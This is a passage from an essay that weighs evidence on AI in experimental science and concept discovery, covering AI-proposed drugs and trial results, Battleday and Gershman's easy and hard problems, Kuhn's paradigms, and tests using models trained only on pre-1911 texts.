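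*Robin* (2025) acknowledges that other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration. It claims only to be the first to propose them for the dry form on the grounds that they help cells clear debris, so the proposal counts as a combination of known ideas. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result held up in cells taken directly from human retinas. Human analysts who worked on the same raw data also reached the same conclusions as Robin, according to Clinical Laboratory International. But nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps patients with dry macular degeneration, and Robin's data analysis relied heavily on instructions written by experts.

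Co-Scientist's search for leukaemia drugs gives a better idea of how often such proposals fail. Gottweis and colleagues showed cancer specialists 30 existing drugs that it had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia. The specialists chose five, and three of those drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. The most potent, binimetinib, had already been tried alone on patients whose leukaemia had returned, with limited success. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to patients at an earlier stage.

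Co-Scientist then had to find candidates that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in a laboratory. Specialists picked three, and only one, KIRA6, had much effect. Its results varied greatly between types of cell:

| Cells | Dose of KIRA6 that halves growth (billionths of a mole per litre) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
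| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

A good cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that leave other cells alone. KIRA6 clearly did this with KG-1a leukaemia cells, which were 18 times as sensitive as the comparison cells. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 were less sensitive than the comparison cells, so a dose high enough to slow them would harm the comparison cells more. The drug might still suit some patients, but these results are too mixed to say simply that it worked.

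In another experiment, Co-Scientist proposed three targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at two of them worked in miniature livers grown from human cells. All of these hit rates are hard to judge without knowing how often drugs picked by experts alone would have succeeded. The specialists also did some of the selecting, so the successes are partly theirs. According to Nature Asia's summary of the Robin and Co-Scientist papers, both teams intend a scientist always to be involved.

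A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has removed people from more of the cycle. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers there added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot built to look for drugs. The combined system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results, with minimal human intervention. Yeast is cheap and safe and divides every couple of hours, so testing ideas on it is about as close to the quick checking possible in mathematics as biology gets. An equally good system studying ageing in people would need decades to get its results.

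Robots could run experiments quickly before language models could direct them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a mobile robotic chemist that did 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, and made a light-driven catalyst six times as effective. Few human chemists could match that pace. But people had chosen the problem and defined what counted as an improvement, so the robot's task was closer to searching than to answering an open question.

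### Drugs in human trials

A drug usually has to pass three phases of trials before regulators approve it. Phase 1 mainly tests whether it is safe, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the first patient a dose in what it called the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

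An earlier 12-week trial involved 71 patients. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging because the disease normally only gets worse, but each group had fewer than twenty patients and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Many drugs that look good at this stage fail in phase 3 trials.

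Other AI drugs have already failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles, and Bilodeau reports that it never got beyond an early trial. She adds that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but might lose this advantage in later phases. That would make sense, because a chemist or an AI system can use existing knowledge to design a molecule to be safe and well absorbed, but often nobody knows whether blocking a particular protein cures a disease until somebody tries it on patients.

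One failure hardly counts against AI, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, its drugs would still fail 80% of the time, so Verge's failure would be almost as likely as if AI had made no difference. By the usual statistical standards, telling the two rates apart reliably would take results from roughly 85 drugs. Few AI drugs have reached trials, so it will be years before anyone has that many results.

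### Is AI lacking something, or are experiments slow?

AI has produced useful hypotheses, designs and drug candidates, but no experimental result as important as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This could be because AI systems lack something that experimental science requires, such as good judgement about messy data. It could also be because laboratory work and trials are slow for everyone, in which case even a perfect AI scientist would have produced few experimental results by December 2026.

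Some evidence suggests that AI lacks judgement about experiments. Kosmos was wrong in about two-fifths of its interpretations. In TasteVal, Claude models were less careful about random variation than the best experts. They also did worse when the scoring was hidden, which matters because experimental scientists usually work without a visible score.

AI systems may also lack information. Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist reads mainly open-access papers and has little access to negative results, because scientists seldom publish experiments that didn't work. An experienced biologist knows of many failures from her own laboratory and from talking to colleagues. A model without that knowledge will tend to suggest ideas that others have tried and abandoned without publishing. Better records could fix this without any improvement in the model's reasoning.

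Slow experiments could limit how much AI speeds up drug development. Suppose a drug takes 15 years to develop, with five spent deciding what to make and ten on laboratory tests and trials. An AI system that made the decisions instantly would still need ten years, so development would be only one and a half times as fast. Agents of the kind that solved problems in 2026 had existed for only a year or two. Even a good drug that they thought of could not have reached patients yet, so we can't judge their ability by the absence of such drugs.

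The need for experiments slows human experts too. Biologists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987 but took twenty years to show by experiment that the repeats were part of an immune system, and nobody considers them poor scientists for it. Claude's enzymes had been public for little more than two months by early December, so it is far too early to judge AI by the fact that their function was still unknown.

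If slow experiments are the main obstacle, AI should do better in fields where experiments give clear results quickly. The evidence mostly fits this. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts at planning experiments in AI research, where experiments take hours, and Claude did well at designing binders, which a laboratory can test directly. Anthropic observes that most AI discoveries so far have come in areas where checking is fast. But the same pattern would appear if AI were bad at reasoning from sparse and noisy results, because fields with slow experiments usually produce such results.

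A controlled comparison could separate the explanations. A laboratory that can afford to test 150 drugs would take an unanswered question, such as which of 2,000 existing drugs slow a particular cancer. An AI system would choose 50 drugs, a team of experts working without AI would choose another 50, and the last 50 would be chosen at random. The testers would not know who had chosen which drug. If the AI's choices succeeded as often as the experts', slow experiments would be the better explanation for AI's lack of major results. If they did no better than the random choices, AI would be missing something important. Repeating the comparison over several rounds would also show whether AI learns as much from each result as the experts do.

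The RBX1 experiment is the closest to such a comparison. AI did far better than its competitors, but they were a mixed group and the task was narrow. Nobody has published an equally direct test on problems that need a new explanation of a disease. The most reasonable interpretation for now is that AI agents have produced no approved drugs or new treatments because experiments are slow, and that weaker judgement about noisy results explains part of the gap in laboratory research, where an answer can come within weeks.

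As AI gets better at producing hypotheses, testing them takes up a larger share of the work. Google DeepMind calls this a new "validation bottleneck". Specialists working with Co-Scientist chose five of 30 candidate leukaemia drugs for laboratory tests. Checking 30 candidate proofs would take a mathematician far less time than testing 30 drugs, because proofs don't need experiments.

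## Can AI systems find the question or invent the concept?

Specialists chose which of Co-Scientist's drugs to test, and people chose nearly all the questions that AI systems answered in 2026. The strongest surviving form of the claim, based on this fact, is that AI can answer a question once people have posed it but can't find the question or invent the concepts that make it answerable. Thomas Wolf made this complaint in 2025, and Dwarkesh Patel moved to a version of it in June 2026, after the unit distance result.

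In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Guo (2026) proposes judging a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. This leaves work such as choosing the problem, reformulating it decisively and creating concepts, though the rule will subtract these too if AI tools learn to do them.

### The easy and hard problems

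Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, argue for the claim in detail by dividing science into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, somebody has already specified an input, an output and a way to score the output. For predicting protein shapes, these are the sequence of amino acids, the three-dimensional structure, and the average distance between the predicted and true positions. An algorithm then searches for the output with the best score. This can take enormous engineering effort, even though the goal is clear from the start.

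The hard problem is to come up with the specification. Battleday and Gershman write that Einstein did not have "a better function approximator in his brain" than other physicists. What set him apart was the problem he was trying to solve. They break the hard problem into two decisions:

- *The domain.* Which phenomena should the theory explain?
- *The constraints.* What must any acceptable theory satisfy, given what scientists already know?

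Once a scientist has chosen the domain and the constraints, searching for the theory is easy. But scientists seldom get both choices right the first time. When they find a contradiction or make a new observation, they change the domain or the constraints and search again. According to Battleday and Gershman, most AI systems start after people have permanently fixed both.

The first example is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that a heated metal gives off a substance called phlogiston and turns into a powder, its calx. STAHLp, a program from the 1980s, "discovered" oxygen from the statements that mercury consists of its calx and phlogiston, and that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. These imply that the calx contains itself, which is absurd. The program searched for the smallest correction and added the gas to the first statement, so that mercury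 and the gas together consist of calx and phlogiston.

Nobody had picked out two such statements for Antoine Lavoisier. Most chemists in continental Europe didn't believe that air could combine with anything, so they weighed solids and liquids and ignored the air around them. Lavoisier decided that air belonged in chemistry and that the weights before and after a reaction had to be equal. These decisions turned the extra weight of heated lead into a question he could answer by measuring.

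The second example is the program AI Feynman, which can recover Newton's law of gravity from a table listing the force between two objects, their masses and positions, and the gravitational constant. The table therefore already contains Newton's idea that these quantities, and no others, determine the force. James Clerk Maxwell had no such table for electromagnetism, only Michael Faraday's data on magnets and currents. He imagined a medium full of spinning vortices. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he added small idle wheels between them, as in a machine. The wheels turned out to be a good model of electric current, and he extended the model step by step until it also covered light.

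AlphaFold, the third example, succeeded partly because its human designers, not the AI, changed the question. The original problem was to explain how a chain of amino acids folds into its final shape. The designers asked only for the final shape, so they could use huge databases of sequences that contain little information about how the chain folds.

People built each of these programs for a single task, so the examples are better evidence of how scientists had used AI up to 2024 than of what AI can do. Battleday and Gershman acknowledge one partial exception, the AI Scientist, which thought of its own changes to small machine-learning programs, tested them and wrote papers about the results. Most of its ideas were modest. Since then, the robot Eve has begun to identify its own questions about yeast. Agents that work on a proof also routinely set themselves smaller questions, such as which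 special case to try first. In the unit distance problem, OpenAI's model dropped the assumption that the number system stays fixed, which is a change of constraint in Battleday and Gershman's sense. But people still set the overall goal in each case.

### Concepts and frameworks

A 2025 RAND commentary made a different distinction, between computations and new conceptual ideas. A conceptual idea is one that people can understand once it is explained in words, and can then build on. Darwin's theory of natural selection and Kekulé's ring structure for benzene are examples. RAND's commentator counted AlphaFold and other AI successes as computations and, as of June 2025, had found no conceptual discovery by a language model.

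By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous AI result of 2026, does worse than the less famous unit distance counterexample. Mathematicians can explain the main idea of the counterexample in a sentence and have already built on it, but nobody can yet claim to understand the whole Riemann proof. The Jacobian counterexample falls in between. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, write that Anthropic's model produced an opaque construction, which was later reverse-engineered and generalised in understandable geometric terms.

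The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made a third distinction in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), between normal science and scientific revolutions. In normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, which determines which questions matter and what an acceptable answer looks like. Occasionally, observations that don't fit cause a crisis, and scientists replace the framework. Around 1900, for example, physicists faced a conflict between Newton's mechanics, which implied that speeds add up, and Maxwell's equations, which gave light one fixed speed. Many tried to reconcile the two with an invisible medium called the aether. Einstein instead gave up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

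The AI proofs of 2026 solved what Kuhn called puzzles, because mathematicians already knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the cycle double cover conjecture had to show. One of Kuhn's main points was that nearly all human research is also puzzle-solving, which he called normal science.

Battleday and Gershman reject equating the easy problem with normal science and the hard problem with revolutions. A first-year graduate student who can't decide what to work on faces the hard problem, even though no revolution is in sight. RAND's examples don't fit Kuhn's distinction between normal science and revolutions either, since Kekulé gave chemists a new concept but left most of their framework in place. The claim can therefore mean that AI doesn't choose good questions, doesn't invent concepts or doesn't replace frameworks, and a single counterexample might refute only one of these.

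Shalyt and colleagues, who are physicists, defend the claim about concepts and frameworks. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical languages, such as calculus. In July 2026 they wrote that AI had discovered new solutions and new equations or laws, but no new principles or mathematical languages.

They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which new idea is worth years of work, rather than to a lack of creativity. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write. The best physicists can sense which ideas are worth pursuing but rarely write down how, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would find plausible, whereas Einstein worked on relativity for a decade.

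Part of this explanation already looks too strong. OpenAI's model went against the consensus on unit distances, and in TasteVal Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts. However, people had given Claude a goal and a score. No program can score a new concept the way Lean checks a proof, because Lean works from fixed axioms and can't determine whether those axioms need replacing. Reinforcement learning has little to reward if people learn only after years whether a concept was worth having.

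### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for the claim about frameworks. The test is to train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that passed would be AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

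One of his own researchers, Zahavy (2026), had just argued in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models would fail. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. If we know that a bag contains only white beans, we can deduce that a handful from it will be white. If we draw many white handfuls, we can conclude by induction that the whole bag is white. If we find white beans on the floor next to the bag, we can guess that they came from it, which is called abduction. Zahavy thinks that models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, and that one could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that a model couldn't have come up with those assumptions. Einstein had too few observations to find them by induction, and he couldn't have deduced them because deduction has to start from assumptions.

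According to The Decoder, Zahavy also distinguishes two kinds of abduction. He accepts that models can choose the best explanation from a set of known ones, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words, and suggests that they would need an internal model of the physical world to do so. He may be right, but his evidence is one historical case. Einstein may have used physical intuition without it being the only way to reach a new principle.

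Several groups have started to train models on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in Nature, reports poor results so far. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. He described observations to it such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a passenger in a lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration, which is a large hint because general relativity grew out of it. The model mostly failed and imitated the style of old physics books.

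Hla's model was far too weak for its failure to mean much. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
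| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions may assume knowledge that nobody had in 1900, which would be unfair to the older models. Even so, we can learn almost nothing about whether AI could discover relativity from a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions.

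The main reason for these scores is probably a lack of good text. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens, of which scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13%, though many of its books are also about science. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, learned from 260 billion tokens (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Much of this text comes from scanned pages full of misread letters. In an experiment, models trained on such scans were only 30% as efficient as models trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but the original ChatGPT was far from able to solve famous open problems.

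Both models also learned mostly or entirely from English, but Einstein and many other leading physicists of his time wrote in German. This would matter a lot for Hassabis's test, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the principle behind the lift experiment, and a prediction that gravity bends light. A model that could read these papers would start with part of the new framework. It would still have to replace Newton's force of gravity with curved space and time, which took Einstein four more years and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

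Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and it also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through wrongly dated documents or a modern editor's footnotes. Modern software for reading scans makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Luo and colleagues also had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their texts, and they don't claim to have caught everything. Hla reports in his model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that his standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and he made a separate version without it.

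Training such a model to hold a conversation can again leak modern knowledge into it. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers and to chat with it, and after training, an early version spoke in lists, as modern chatbots do. Luo and colleagues avoided this by accepting a training answer only if practically all its words appeared in a passage from before 1914. Leaks can only help a model to pass, so they don't explain failures like Hla's. But if a model did produce general relativity, sceptics would reasonably ask whether it had learned the theory from a stray footnote in its training data.

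*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, though it would be much easier than training a new model. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that some models failed more obviously, with disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914" in up to 20% of their outputs. It concludes that only training from scratch on period texts is sure to avoid anachronism.

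Researchers can also test a modern model by disguising the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters saw two rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the phenomenon. The experiment covered five episodes, three historical and two constructed for comparison. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless ones, it was right in 48%, which is about chance. It still got relativity right every time because it could recognise the formula.

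This result can't show whether the model was remembering history or using ordinary understanding, because removing the names also cut its score from 83% to 25% in the two constructed episodes, which had no famous history to remember. Names carry meaning, and a human physicist would also find it hard to choose between theories about unnamed quantities. The task is also much easier than inventing an explanation, because the model only has to pick the better of two.

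### What AI has proposed so far

The claim is easiest to refute for conjectures, because computers have proposed good ones for decades. Shalyt and colleagues list Graffiti, which makes conjectures about graphs (networks of dots joined by lines), and the Ramanujan Machine, which looks for formulas for constants such as π. Specialists have worked on some of these programs' conjectures. In 1988 the mathematician Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture that the average distance between two dots in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of dots with no lines between them. People chose the kind of statement these programs looked for, but nobody had asked those particular questions before.

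In a particle physics case from February 2026, a language model found a simple general formula behind physicists' complicated expressions for how certain particles scatter. Anthropic notes that the same approach has already led to results about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. So specialists built on the model's idea, but people had identified the problem, and the main result would have been interesting without the simpler formula.

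The unit distance counterexample is still the best candidate for a concept invented by AI. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers it a real conceptual advance because the model introduced new abstractions on a small scale. He also says it combined ideas from the existing literature, and he doesn't rank it with Einstein's work. The long chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof could turn out to be a more important concept, but Alpöge and Claude found it together and few people understand it yet. If Claude's unexplained enzymes really were unknown before, they have given biologists a new question.

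There is no clear case from 2026 of specialists adopting a definition or research programme that an AI system proposed by itself. However, there has been little time for this to happen. The agents behind this year's results are still new, and mathematicians took decades to recognise the value of Galois's ideas. An AI-made definition could also already be in use without anyone noticing its origin.

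Two proposals from August 2026 would let researchers measure progress at finding questions sooner. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) suggests giving a system only the literature up to a certain date, asking it for promising questions, and checking which ones scientists went on to study. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for questions where papers contradict each other, where a claim rests on a single source, or where nobody has examined an assumption. This paper also compares the system's questions with later literature.

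Such a test scores a system against what scientists actually did rather than an expert's opinion, which is a clear improvement. But it rewards the system for predicting what scientists will find interesting. A question as strange as Einstein's might score zero for years, while a dull but fashionable one would score well. The test therefore suits the everyday questions of normal science better than revolutionary ones.

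### Is this a fair thing to ask?

Thousands of physicists could read the literature of 1911, but only Einstein developed general relativity from it, although the mathematician David Hilbert was close behind him on the final equations. Almost all of those physicists would have failed Hassabis's test. A model that passed it without any leaks would therefore have shown an extraordinary ability, but failing wouldn't show that a model lacked an ability ordinary physicists have.

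Defenders of the claim can reply that it concerns whether a kind of thinking is possible, however rare it is. Einstein's success shows that people can replace a framework, and nobody has a comparable example for AI. Most physicists never replace one, but on this view they think the same way Einstein did on a smaller scale, whereas a language model does something else. Battleday and Gershman support this view by arguing that graduate students regularly make modest conceptual advances. If that is right, the fact that most people can't replace a framework either does not refute the claim.

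But their reply also lowers the standard for AI. If a graduate student's choice of a problem uses the same ability as the discovery of relativity, then small reformulations by AI are also evidence of that ability. If only revolutions count, the graduate students' choices are no longer relevant, and the absence of an AI revolution after a year or two is about what we would expect from an equally small number of very good physicists. Zahavy avoids this difficulty by claiming that language models are structurally incapable of the jump. If that is true, the rarity of revolutions doesn't matter, but the claim needs an argument about how the models work, and so far Zahavy relies mostly on the historical example.

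AI systems may also fail to find a revolution in physics because no simple and testable one is left for anyone to find. Shalyt and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it is too early to say so. They suggest giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, where the experimenters know that a simple theory exists. In one study of this kind, Mullainathan and colleagues gave a specialised model simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

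A test set in an artificial world avoids the main weakness of the 1911 test, because there is no later literature to leak. Physicists could take the same test, provided the hidden laws were unfamiliar to them too. If today's agents found the laws about as often as the physicists did, it would be hard to claim that only people can invent the concepts a theory needs. If the physicists regularly succeeded and the agents never did, that claim would have the kind of evidence it has lacked.
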